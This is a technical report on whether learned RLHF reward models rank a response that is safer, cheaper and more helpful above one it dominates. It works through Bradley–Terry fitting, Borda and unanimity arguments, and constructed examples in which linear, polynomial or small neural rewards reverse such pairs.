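# Do Learned Reward Models Respect Dominance Across Safety, Cost and Helpfulness?

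## What it means for a reward model to respect dominance

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its output. People cannot rate every response the language model produces during training, so the reward model scores the responses instead. Developers first train the reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

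People judge responses on several criteria at once, including safety, the cost of following the advice, and helpfulness. These criteria often conflict, so somebody has to decide how much help is worth how much risk. In some pairs, though, one response is safer, cheaper and more helpful than the other, so no trade-off is needed. A reward model respects dominance if it never gives the worse response in such a pair the higher score. Nothing in the usual training procedure enforces this standard, so it is worth checking even though it may sound easy to meet.

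### From comparisons to a single score

The standard procedure follows OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine responses yield 36. To build the reward model, they took a version of GPT-3 already fine-tuned on written demonstrations, removed the final layer, which scores possible next words, and trained the network to output a single scalar instead. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same architecture, in which a linear transformation maps the network's internal representation of the prompt and response to the reward.

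What connects comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model says that the chance of a person preferring response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise the average, over all the comparisons in the data set, of

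loss(θ) = −log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response that the person chose and y_l the one that the person rejected. If the model scores the chosen response 1 higher, the comparison contributes a loss of 0.31. With equal scores it contributes 0.69, and if the model has the pair the wrong way round by 1, the loss is 1.31. The loss therefore penalises wrong orderings, but it also goes on rewarding wider gaps on pairs that the model already orders correctly.

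The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues used this to shift their scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero. A reward of 2.3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores, which is enough to test dominance because the test only checks which of two responses scores higher.

A single scalar also ranks any two responses, whether or not the people who supplied the comparisons had a settled view of the pair. The corresponding assumption about people, which decision theorists call completeness, is that a person faced with any two options prefers one or is indifferent. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. In their autonomous driving example, an expert may decline to choose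 between two alternatives because neither is better on both speed and safety. They treat this refusal as rational and informative, though the usual practice is to discard such answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, on preference data, lists completeness among the axioms that developers rely on to justify a scalar reward, and adds that real preferences satisfy essentially none of these axioms, partly because preferences are multidimensional.

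Reward models also fit human choices only loosely. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some groups of labellers predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of a held-out group with 69.6%. An error rate near 30% is not alarming if the errors fall on close calls, where people themselves disagree, but it would be much more alarming if some fell on pairs where one response is better in every respect. The accuracy figure does not show which kinds of pairs the model gets wrong.

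### Attributes, dominance and violations

An attribute is one way responses can differ, which here means safety, cost or helpfulness. Higher scores are always better, so a response that costs little to follow gets a high cost score. For example, a user might ask how to clear a blocked kitchen drain and receive three answers, with illustrative scores out of ten.

| Advice | Safety | Cost (10 = cheapest) | Helpfulness |
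|---|---|---|---|
| A: use a plunger | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| B: rent a powered drain auger | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| C: pour in a caustic gel that dissolves only grease | 5 | 7 | 4 |

The plunger (A) is safer and cheaper than the rented auger (B), but the auger clears blockages that the plunger can't, so there is a trade-off between them. There is also a trade-off between the auger and the gel (C), because the gel costs less but is less safe and less helpful. The plunger dominates the gel because it is safer, cheaper and more helpful.

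One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. It strictly dominates if it is better on all of them, as A is better than C. *GPDPO* (2026), which presents a training method that uses dominance to select comparisons, contrasts the strict definition, which discards any pair with a tie on some attribute, with the ordinary one, which keeps the pair if one response is no worse on any attribute and better on at least one. The ordinary definition yields more pairs, but the strict one is less exposed to small scoring errors, because a tie misjudged by a point may really be a trade-off.

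A dominance violation is a case in which the reward model gives the dominated option the higher score, here r(C) > r(A). The violation rate is the share of dominated pairs in a test set on which this happens:

violation rate = (dominated pairs that the reward model orders wrongly) / (all dominated pairs).

The violation rate excludes trade-offs, so ordinary accuracy cannot replace it. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, 100 of them dominated, and people chose the dominating response in all 100. A reward model with 72% accuracy makes 280 errors. Its violation rate would be zero if all 280 errors were on trade-offs, and 100% if they included every dominated pair.

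### Why dominance needs no agreed weights

Most complaints about a reward model's rankings invite the reply that the person complaining weighs the attributes differently. That reply works for A and B, because people can rank them either way without making a mistake. Let w_s, w_c and w_h be the non-negative weights on safety, cost and helpfulness. The weighted total of A exceeds that of B by 3w_s + 6w_c − 3w_h, which is positive for someone who weights the three attributes equally and negative for someone who puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness and 10% on each of the others.

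The difference between A's score and C's is 4w_s + 2w_c + 2w_h, which cannot be negative when the weights are non-negative. The result does not depend on adding the attributes together. A rule that looks at safety first and uses the other attributes only to break ties also puts A above C. More generally, a monotone rule, under which raising one attribute's score never lowers the total, never puts C above A. Under weak dominance, two options tie if the only attribute on which they differ has zero weight, but a tie is not a reversal. A rule can put the dominated option ahead only if it penalizes safety, low cost or helpfulness.

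This matters because weights are rarely settled, even within one project. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. That change can reverse which response is better when the two involve a trade-off, but not when one dominates the other. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each attribute as a voter and calls it a minimal requirement that a response that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another should receive the higher reward.

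Respecting dominance is a minimal requirement, so the test is informative mainly when a model fails it. A reward model that responded only to helpfulness and ignored safety would never violate dominance on strictly dominated pairs, since the dominating response is always more helpful. A low violation rate is therefore no evidence that the model's weights on safety, cost and helpfulness are sensible.

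### The omitted-attribute defence

The one serious defense of a reward model that scores C above A is that the list of attributes is incomplete. Perhaps the gel takes no physical effort, and many of the people who supplied the comparisons have weak wrists. If we add a column for ease of use and give the gel 9 and the plunger 4, the dominated pair becomes a trade-off. This reasoning is sound, because three attributes do not cover everything people want from an answer, and a violation relative to a short list may not be one relative to a longer list.

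This defence is always available, because for any reversal one can posit an attribute on which the losing option was better. If that were enough, the claim that the reward model respects people's values would have no content. The defender therefore has to name the attribute and score it without referring to the reward model's own output. People must value the attribute, which one can check by holding safety, cost and helpfulness fixed, varying only ease of use, and seeing what they choose. The reward model's score must also rise with ease of use, or else something else produced the reversal. Finally, ease of use must be worth enough to make up for four points of safety, two of cost and two of helpfulness, and the same trade-off rate should predict choices in pairs that were not used to estimate it.

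Even that may not be enough if the only evidence is comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a labeller whose choices depend on the reward she would endorse on reflection, how much attention she gives it, and a default lean toward one of the responses. Without further restrictions, many mixtures of the three fit the same choices equally well. If the leans can be written as a score for each response, the fitted reward includes those scores. It then ranks a pair the wrong way round whenever the difference in default scores opposes the difference in reward and is larger than that difference after weighting by attention. Suppose the plunger's merits count for only 0.4 in her choices because she is skimming, and a habitual lean toward branded products counts for 0.9 the other way. The fitted reward then favours the gel by 0.5. A labeller who had thought hard and really did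 value ease of use could produce the same data.

Telling these two people apart takes another kind of observation, such as whether labellers change their choice after being told about the gel's hazard and price. If most switch to the plunger, inattention explains the original choices and the defence fails. If they stay with the gel and give ease of use as the reason, the defence is much stronger. Whether a developer ought to honour everything that moves people's choices is a further question, but it concerns which attributes should count, and people can debate that openly once the attribute has been named.

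### Three neighbouring ideas, and two meanings of "cost"

Several other properties of reward models have similar names. One is unanimity, which concerns agreement across people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way: if every annotator prefers one response to another, the learned reward must rank them the same way. This can conflict with dominance across attributes. If every annotator carelessly picked the gel, unanimity would require C to score above A.

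Stochastic dominance compares probability distributions of a single quantity. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* to ask whether, for every level of harm, a newly trained policy is no more likely than a reference policy to exceed it. This compares the two policies' full distributions of outputs on one attribute, harm.

A third property concerns how a response's score changes when training data are added. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, trained six Llama models on preference data and observed that a training step on a comparison could lower the score of the response that the comparison favoured. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) shows that this can happen even in a linear model. If the favoured response has less of some feature than its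 rival, the new comparison lowers that feature's weight, which can also lower the favoured response's score. A model can still respect dominance perfectly when this happens, because the rival's score may fall further.

The literature on safety training uses the word "cost" differently from this report. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and trained two networks on the results, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. A response with a low cost in this sense is harmless, whatever it would take to act on it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ranks responses by r − λc, where c is harmfulness and λ sets how heavily it counts. Its abstract also uses "cost" in the everyday sense, in a phrase about avoiding "the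 cost of repeated weight updates".

From here on, "harm score" means the learned measure of harmfulness, and "cost" means what a response or action uses up, such as money, time or tokens (the word fragments that language models process and that providers usually charge for). An experiment in which a method reduces "cost" in the sense of Dai and colleagues therefore bears on the safety attribute, but it doesn't show whether a reward model can recognise which of two plans uses fewer resources.

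A reward model may not always be able to respect dominance, because its only input is the tokens of the prompt and the response. If two assistants return the same sentence, one at once and the other after forty seconds and two dollars' worth of database queries, the reward model must give them the same score. The score can reflect the length of a response, and the model may well have learned from its training text that renting machinery costs more than using a plunger. But a price or delay that the text neither states nor implies cannot affect the score. If the two responses are also worded differently, their scores will usually differ, but not because of the hidden expense, so the more expensive response may score higher by accident.

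Human labels can also leave out cost. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers record twelve facts about responses, including whether a response made things up, gave harmful advice or contained violent content, but none concerned money, time or tokens. A fair test on cost therefore has to include the cost in the model's input. Otherwise a reversal on cost reflects missing information. That is still a problem for anyone who relies on the score, but it is a different problem from having the information and ranking the pair wrongly.

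### From a reward gap to the policy

A reward model's errors matter because of what training does with them. Developers usually choose the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a base model, the language model as it stood before this stage. Halpern and colleagues give the objective as

expected r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(policy, base),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how hard training pushes toward high reward. If training could reach the exact optimum, the resulting policy would be

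π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)).

Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing the expression for the gel by the expression for the plunger gives the relative odds:

π(C) / π(A) = [π_base(C) / π_base(A)] × exp(β (r(C) − r(A))).

Suppose the reward model scores C, the gel, above A, the plunger, by 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a mild error, equivalent to predicting that 62% of people would choose the gel. At β = 4, the gap multiplies the odds of recommending the gel over the plunger by exp(4 × 0.5) = e² ≈ 7.4. If the base model was three times as likely to recommend the plunger as the gel, training raises the dominated gel's share of these two recommendations from 25% to 71%. The same gap would multiply the odds by only 1.6 at β = 1, but by 148 at β = 10. Halpern and colleagues point out more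 generally that errors that look minor when the reward model is fitted can grow in this way once a policy is optimised against it.

Some authors divide the reward by β instead of multiplying by it. In the r − λc paper, Chittepu and colleagues write the factor as exp(r/β), so a smaller β gives the reward more influence, and β = 4 above corresponds to 0.25 in their notation. The formula describes an ideal optimum that real training only approximates, so 7.4 indicates the rough size of the effect but does not predict it for any particular model.

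Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the policy, by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-N). The size of the gap doesn't matter here. If the sample includes both the plunger and the gel, a violation of even 0.01 means the user never sees the plunger.

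## How fitting comparisons can reverse a ranking that every attribute supports

A reward model can score the gel above the plunger even if labellers always pick the safer response when they compare two on safety, the cheaper one when they compare on cost, and the more helpful one when they compare on helpfulness. Whether fitting a reward to those comparisons produces such a dominance violation depends largely on how far the model can change the score of one response without changing the scores of others.

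### When each response has its own score

The case with the most freedom is the reassuring one. Fix a prompt and a finite set of responses, and let the fit give each response any score whatever. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and D for the distribution from which the developer draws both responses in a comparison. The Borda score, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, is a response's average chance of winning such a comparison:

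Borda(y) = average of P(y ≻ z) over z drawn from D,

where a response drawn against itself counts as half a win. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly by this score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof and trace its central identity back to Zermelo, who worked on the same model before Bradley and Terry.

With unlimited data, the loss is the average of −P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over pairs drawn from D. Its derivative with respect to the score r(y) is

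D(y) × average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At a minimum this derivative is zero for every response, so

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The fitted reward may therefore mispredict individual pairs, but it predicts the right average win rate for every response. The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with it, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

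Unanimity then follows. Suppose everyone prefers a to b. Anyone who prefers b to some third response z also prefers a to z, so a beats z at least as often as b does. Since a also always beats b, it has the higher Borda score and therefore the higher reward. The argument requires each voter to have a consistent ranking, but it doesn't require voters to agree on anything else or the Bradley–Terry model to describe accurately how people choose.

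It does need a finite minimum. If there are only two responses and everyone prefers a, the loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, so the fit never converges. That is harmless here because the gap grows in the right direction.

The requirement that every pair appear in the data is more serious. In a constructed case, six people rank four responses. Two rank them a, b, d, c; two rank them c, a, b, d; one ranks them c, d, a, b; and one ranks them d, c, a, b. All six prefer a to b. Suppose the developer collects comparisons only of a with c, c with d, and d with b. Response a beats c two times in six, c and d split evenly, and b beats d four times in six. The fit reproduces these rates exactly by placing response a 0.69 below c, d level with c, and b 0.69 above d. Response b therefore scores 1.39 above a, even though each response's score can vary freely and no one misjudged a comparison.

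### A safety preference that every user shares

Voters may also agree only in part, wanting different things from a system but all wanting it to avoid certain harms. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) prove that, under strong assumptions, a single reward does not average this shared concern away.

They study reinforcement learning in which users compare trajectories, which are sequences of L states and actions. They assume that each user's reward for a step is the sum of a personal part and a shared part, which is −K if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Let M be the largest absolute value of the personal part across all users and steps. If K > 2LM, a single reward learned from unlimited comparisons scores every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

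The bound ensures that users agree. With ten steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, a trajectory's personal total lies between −10 and 10, so the totals of two trajectories can differ by at most 20. A penalty of 21 for a single unsafe step outweighs any such difference, so every user prefers the safe trajectory. By the unanimity argument above, the learned reward also ranks the safe trajectory higher, provided that each trajectory's score can be fitted independently. If the learned score has to be a sum of rewards for individual steps, trajectories that share steps also share parameters, and the argument no longer applies.

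The theorem therefore assumes unlimited data, comparisons of complete trajectories, and an additive penalty that is the same for everyone and large enough to override all other goals. The learned ranking preserves the shared part of the preferences but does not fairly average the rest. A companion theorem gives the share of the data above which one group determines the whole learned ranking. With ten trajectories, a share above 90% is always enough. Lin and Brown trained a reward model on simulated movement tasks in which users with one goal supplied ten times as much data as the others. Safe trajectories still scored above unsafe ones, but among equally safe trajectories, those that suited the majority's goal scored higher than those that suited the minority's.

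This is encouraging for gross safety failures. But dominance must also hold when both responses are safe and differ only in degree. An auger and a plunger, for example, are both legal, ordinary ways to clear a drain, and nobody attaches an overwhelming penalty to either. When the model's scores depend on shared parameters, the size of a difference matters, and the scores can fail to reflect a small advantage even if every voter recognises it.

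### Linear rewards and the unanimity theorem

A practical reward model must score responses outside its training data, so it computes all its scores from the same parameters instead of fitting a separate score for each response. The simplest such model is a linear reward, where each response has a fixed feature vector x and receives the score θ·x, the sum of its features weighted by the entries of θ. Freezing a pretrained network and training only its last layer produces a reward of this form.

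Linearity rules out many rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, illustrate this with three responses that have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse. If the voters unanimously wanted one of the other four orders, no weights could produce it.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that unanimity can fail even without this obstacle. They assume that each voter's own ranking comes from some linear reward. Any one voter's weights then order every unanimous pair correctly, so a linear reward that respects unanimity always exists. They also assume that the developer knows how every voter ranks every pair. The fit chooses θ to minimise

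sum over all pairs of (number of voters who prefer a to b) × ℓ(r(b) − r(a)),

where the loss function ℓ sets the penalty for a given gap in scores. Choosing ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t) gives the Bradley–Terry loss.

Their theorem covers any non-negative ℓ that somewhere falls below its value at zero and is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex. Requiring ℓ to fall below its value at zero excludes losses for which setting all the weights to zero is optimal, which would tie every response. The Bradley–Terry, exponential and hinge losses all qualify. For every such loss, there are responses and voters for which the best-fitting linear reward reverses a unanimous preference. Because the data are complete, collecting more labels on the same responses would not remove the reversal.

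The voters in this theorem are people, but Hollender and Kraiczy propose treating attributes as the voters instead. If each attribute votes for whichever response scores higher on it, a strictly dominating response wins unanimously, so a failure of unanimity is a dominance violation. An attribute's number of votes corresponds to its share of the labellers' comparisons, as when a developer asks some labellers to judge helpfulness and others to judge harmlessness and pools the results. The unanimity requirement also applies more often in this setting, because three attributes can easily agree about a pair, while a large group of raters rarely does.

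This requires the extra assumption that each attribute corresponds to a direction in the model's feature space. Hollender and Kraiczy call the assumption a simplification and motivate it with evidence that networks represent some high-level concepts roughly this way.

### How a unanimous pair ends up in the wrong order

Ge and colleagues begin their proof with the two-feature responses a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A share p of the voters ranks them a, b, c, and the rest rank them c, b, a. Since the voters disagree about every pair, very large gaps between scores would increase the loss, so the best weights are finite. For the Bradley–Terry loss with p = 2/3, they are about (0.47, 0), which give scores of about 0.94, 0.47 and 0.

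Suppose we add a near-copy of each response with slightly less of the first feature. For a small positive ε, the copies of a and b are a′ = (2 − ε, 1) and b′ = (1 − ε, 1). The copy of c also gains a little of the second feature, so c′ = (−ε, δε), with δ between 0 and 1. The majority now ranks the six responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the minority ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Both groups rank c′ above c.

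If ε were zero, each copy would coincide with its original, so the loss would be four times the loss on the original three responses, plus a constant, and the best weights would stay at (0.47, 0). Ge and colleagues show by continuity that the weights move only slightly when ε is small but positive. The score of c′ is then about −0.47ε, while c scores 0, so the fitted reward ranks c above c′ although every voter prefers c′.

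The fit puts c and c′ in the wrong order because they are so close together that doing so raises their loss by only about a quarter of ε. Correcting the order would mean moving the weights a substantial distance from (0.47, 0), which would raise the loss on the disputed pairs by an amount that does not shrink with ε. For small enough ε, that increase is larger than the reduction in loss on c and c′, so the weights that minimize the total loss leave the two in the wrong order.

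The printed proof contains a slip, but the theorem still holds. The majority's ranking must come from some linear reward, and the proof gives that reward the weights (1, 1). With these weights, c′ scores −ε + δε, which is negative, so it ranks below c, which scores 0. The majority ranks c′ above c. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof has an incorrect parameter value, which can be corrected. The weights (δ/2, 1), for instance, work. They give a, a′, b, b′, c′ and c the scores 1 + δ, 1 + δ − δε/2, 1 + δ/2, 1 + δ/2 − δε/2, δε/2 and 0, so for ε below 1 all six responses are in the majority's order.

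Under the corrected weights, the majority cares almost entirely about the second feature when δ is small. That majority supplies two thirds of the votes in the Bradley–Terry version above, yet the fit gives the second feature almost no weight.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain this by treating the weights as a limited budget, and illustrate it with a single voter. Suppose the voter's weights are (0.1, 1) and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The voter scores them 0.1, 0 and 0.009, and so prefers c to b. With no limit on the weights, the fit could drive the loss toward zero by scaling up the voter's own weights indefinitely. But if the weight vector must have length 1, the best fit is close to (1, 0). The differences between a and the other two responses lie almost entirely along the first feature, and they are about seventy times as long as the difference between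 b and c. Putting most of the weight on the first feature therefore reduces the loss most, and c ends up ranked below b.

Disagreement between voters creates a similar limit even when no one imposes one. When some voters prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, a wide gap between the two rewards in either direction incurs a large penalty from the voters who disagree. Under this limit, frequent comparisons and comparisons between very different responses influence the fit most. A pair on which voters are unanimous has little influence if it is rarely compared or its responses differ only slightly.

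Many developers already remove disagreement from the data by replacing the individual votes on a pair with the majority verdict before fitting. With free scores, this amounts to ranking responses by how many majority contests they win, which also respects unanimity. For linear rewards, Ge and colleagues prove that it cannot always prevent such reversals, because any rule that uses only the majority verdicts and returns a linear reward must sometimes violate unanimity.

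Ge and colleagues give an example with nine responses and four features. Eight responses have the value 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others. The ninth, c*, has the value 1/5 on all four, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Its score is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always less than the largest absolute value among the weights, so at least one of the other eight outscores it. For each of those eight, Ge and colleagues construct a group of five voters who all prefer c* to that response. Every group produces the same majority preferences, so the rule returns the same weights for all of them. For at least one group, the rule therefore ranks a response above c* even though all five voters prefer c*.

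### A worked example with four options

The following constructed example adapts the simplest case of Hollender and Kraiczy's first theorem, which also covers polynomial rewards. Its two attributes, helpfulness and safety, are also the features of the linear reward. Labellers compare every pair three times, twice on helpfulness and once on safety, and always answer correctly.

| Option | Helpfulness (x) | Safety (y) | Limiting reward (−x − y) |
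|---|---|---|---|
| c0 | δ | δ | −2δ |
| c1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c2 | 1.521 | −2.041 | 0.52 |
| c3 | 1.876 | −2.752 | 0.88 |

Here δ is a small positive number, so c0 is slightly more helpful and slightly safer than c1 and therefore dominates it. The attributes conflict in the other five pairs because c2 and c3 are more helpful but much less safe.

If each option had its own free score, the Borda theorem would give a ranking by the sum of each option's chances of winning against the other three. These sums are 2 for c3, 5/3 for both c0 and c2, and 2/3 for c1, so c0 would tie for second place and c1 would come last.

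The linear fit behaves differently. Let δ shrink to zero, so that c0 and c1 merge at the origin, where any linear reward is 0. Two weights are enough to give c2 and c3 any scores r2 and r3, so the identity from the Borda proof still holds for those two options: their predicted wins must equal their actual wins. Option c2 wins two thirds of its comparisons with each of the merged options and one third of those with c3. Option c3 wins two thirds against each of the others. This gives

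2σ(r2) + σ(r2 − r3) = 5/3,

2σ(r3) + σ(r3 − r2) = 2.

The solution is r2 ≈ 0.521 and r3 ≈ 0.876. As a check, σ(0.521) ≈ 0.627, σ(0.876) ≈ 0.706 and σ(0.355) ≈ 0.588. The left-hand sides are therefore 2 × 0.627 + 0.412 ≈ 1.67 and 2 × 0.706 + 0.588 = 2.00.

These scores determine the weights w_h on helpfulness and w_s on safety. Moving from c2 to c3 adds 0.355 of helpfulness and removes 0.711 of safety, twice as much, and the score must rise by 0.355, so w_h − 2w_s = 1. The score of c2 requires 1.521w_h − 2.041w_s = 0.521. Up to rounding, the only solution is w_h = −1 and w_s = −1. The fitted model therefore penalises both helpfulness and safety, even though every labeller preferred more helpfulness or more safety.

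For a small positive δ, the weights stay close to these values. At δ = 0.001 they are about −0.92 and −0.94, so c0 scores −0.0019 and c1 scores 0. The dominated option, c1, ranks higher until δ reaches about 0.013.

Another linear reward, with a weight of 0.42 on helpfulness and none on safety, ranks the options c3, c2, c0, c1, which agrees with the majority on all six pairs. At δ = 0.001, it orders 13 of the 18 comparisons correctly, against 10 for the reward that the fit selects. But its total Bradley–Terry loss, counting each pair once, is slightly higher, at 3.913 compared with 3.904. The selected reward's negative weights match the sizes of the disputed gaps slightly better, which reduces the loss more than ordering a nearly tied pair correctly does.

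The reversal between c0 and c1 does no harm in itself, since the two are almost identical and a gap of 0.0019 hardly affects the policy. But because both weights are negative, the reward reverses every strictly dominated pair, however large the difference. A new response one unit more helpful and one unit safer than c1 would score about 1.86 below it. At β = 4, optimising a policy against this reward would cut the odds of the better response relative to c1 by a factor of roughly 1,700.

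The objection is a fair criticism of the training data, because labellers in this example never compare two options of which one is clearly better on both attributes. If c0 exceeded c1 by 0.02 on each attribute instead of 0.001, the fitted model would rank them correctly. The example shows that correct labels and complete comparisons are not enough to guarantee that a model respects dominance, but it relies on a dominated pair whose options are much closer together than those in the disputed pairs.

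The same reversal can occur with cost included. Suppose every option has a cost score equal to its safety score, so that c0 becomes (δ, δ, δ) and c1 becomes (0, 0, 0). Two thirds of the comparisons are still on helpfulness, and the remaining third is split equally between safety and cost. Safety and cost rank every pair the same way, so the pattern of wins does not change. The score is now w_h x + (w_s + w_c) y, where w_c is the weight on cost, and the best fit again approaches −x − y. The data determine only the sum w_s + w_c. If the fit divides that sum evenly, the three weights approach −1, −1/2 and −1/2. Option c0 still receives a lower score than c1, even though it is safer, cheaper and more helpful.

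This reversal depends on the exact match between safety and cost. If the cost scores varied independently, the four options would generally not lie in one plane. Three weights could then give them any relative scores, and the Borda argument would put c0 back above c1. With three attributes that vary independently, a violation of this kind needs at least five options. Nasipuri and colleagues prove more generally that some linear reward satisfies every unanimous preference if the number of options exceeds the number of features by at most one and the options have no special alignment. They add that in practice responses far outnumber features, so developers cannot count on this protection.

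## Whether larger models, more even data or explicit constraints prevent the reversal

In the four-option example, a reward with only two weights had to fit the scores of several options, and the best fit penalised both helpfulness and safety. A developer could try to avoid this by using a more flexible reward function, choosing the comparisons more evenly, or forbidding reversals as part of the fit. There are theorems about all three, and the last has also been tested on real rankings.

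### More flexible reward functions

A quadratic reward prevents the reversal in the four-option example. Its extra terms in x², xy and y² allow any combination of scores for the four options, so the Borda argument applies and c0, the dominating option, scores above c1.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the reversal returns when the set of options is larger. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree d, they construct d(d+1) + 2 options on which the best-fitting reward again ranks a dominated option above the one that dominates it. That is 4 options for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. Two attributes are enough for every degree, with two thirds of the votes on one and one third on the other.

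The construction starts with c0 and c1 merged at the origin, as in the four-option example. Hollender and Kraiczy place the other d(d+1) options on d parallel lines, with d+1 options on each, so that the reward −x − y produces exactly the scores that a fit with free scores would give.

The polynomial −x − y is the only best fit of degree d. If another produced the same scores, the difference between the two would be zero at d+1 points on each of the d lines, and therefore along the whole of each line, because its degree is at most d. The difference would then be a constant multiple of the product of the lines' equations. That product is not zero at the origin but the difference is, so the constant is zero and the two polynomials are the same. Moving c0 slightly away from c1 changes the fit only slightly, so near the origin it still penalises both attributes.

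Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer of d ReLU units. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a line and rises linearly on the other, so the network's reward consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. There are at most 1 + d + d(d−1)/2 pieces. The construction puts most of the options in d groups, each with three times as many options as there are pieces, so at least three options in every group share a piece. Three points that are not in a line determine a flat piece, which again leaves no freedom to adjust the reward near the dominated pair. The construction needs 27 options for two hidden units and 1,683 for ten. The theorem also assumes that the network's parameters are bounded.

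Both theorems fix the size of the model first and then choose options on which a model of that size fails. For a fixed set of options with complete comparisons, a large enough polynomial or network can give every option its own score, so the Borda argument again protects against the reversal. The theorems therefore show that no fixed size is safe on every data set, but they do not rule out that a larger model helps on a given one.

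### What the fit has to ration

In the one-voter example of a limited budget, where the fitted weights must have length 1, reversing one of the voter's preferences improves the fit. The weights (1, 0) rank option b above option c, although the voter prefers c, and give a total Bradley–Terry loss of 1.32. The voter's own weights, rescaled to length 1, order all three pairs correctly but give a loss of 1.98. Among weights that don't rank b above c, the lowest loss is 1.49, from weights that tie the two. Compared with (1, 0), these weights reduce the loss on the pair b and c by about 0.005 but increase the combined loss on the other two pairs by about 0.18.

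Raising the limit on the weight vector's length prevents the reversal in this case. Once the limit exceeds about 7.5, option a, the voter's favourite, is already so far ahead that widening its lead barely reduces the loss, and the best fit orders b and c correctly.

The developer cannot remove the limit in this way when it comes from disagreement between voters. A more flexible reward can still help, because it may have enough parameters to fit both the disputed gaps and the pair on which everyone agrees. In Hollender and Kraiczy's constructions, fitting the disputed gaps uses all the parameters.

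It is hard to say how often this happens in a real reward model. A model with billions of parameters has far more parameters than training comparisons, so it could in principle fit each training response separately. But most preference data sets compare each response with only a few others, whereas the Borda argument requires complete comparisons. The argument also does not cover responses outside the training set, which are the ones a policy will produce.

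The theorems also keep the features fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network, including the layers that compute the features. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their results extend to deeper networks on fixed features and to transformers (the architecture of current language models) of any fixed size. Their dominated pairs are near-copies in purpose-built instances, and they do not estimate how common such pairs are.

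### What richer features change

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask what happens when the features become more detailed. A reward's excess loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every pair's true win rate. They split this excess exactly into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the features do not distinguish two responses, so the reward must score them equally. The agreement cost arises when no single score per response can reproduce the win rates that can be inferred from the features.

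In their example, response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1, each two thirds of the time. Three attributes can produce this pattern if safety ranks the responses 1, 2, 3, cost ranks them 2, 3, 1, and helpfulness ranks them 3, 1, 2. With a single feature that does not separate response 1 from response 3, all the excess loss is embedding loss. With a second feature that separates them, all of it is agreement cost, because no set of scores can place 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1.

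Dong and colleagues conclude that features can be too rich as well as too poor. They report that total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features on several preference data sets, including sushi rankings and joke ratings.

The decomposition alone does not imply an optimum between coarse and fine features. In the example, the best reward under either feature set gives all three responses the same score, and the excess loss in both cases is about 0.06 per comparison of two different responses. More generally, any reward that a model can compute from coarse features can also be computed from finer features that contain them, so adding features cannot raise the best achievable loss when data is unlimited and the final layer is unrestricted. An optimum in the middle has to come from something else, such as finite data or a restricted final layer.

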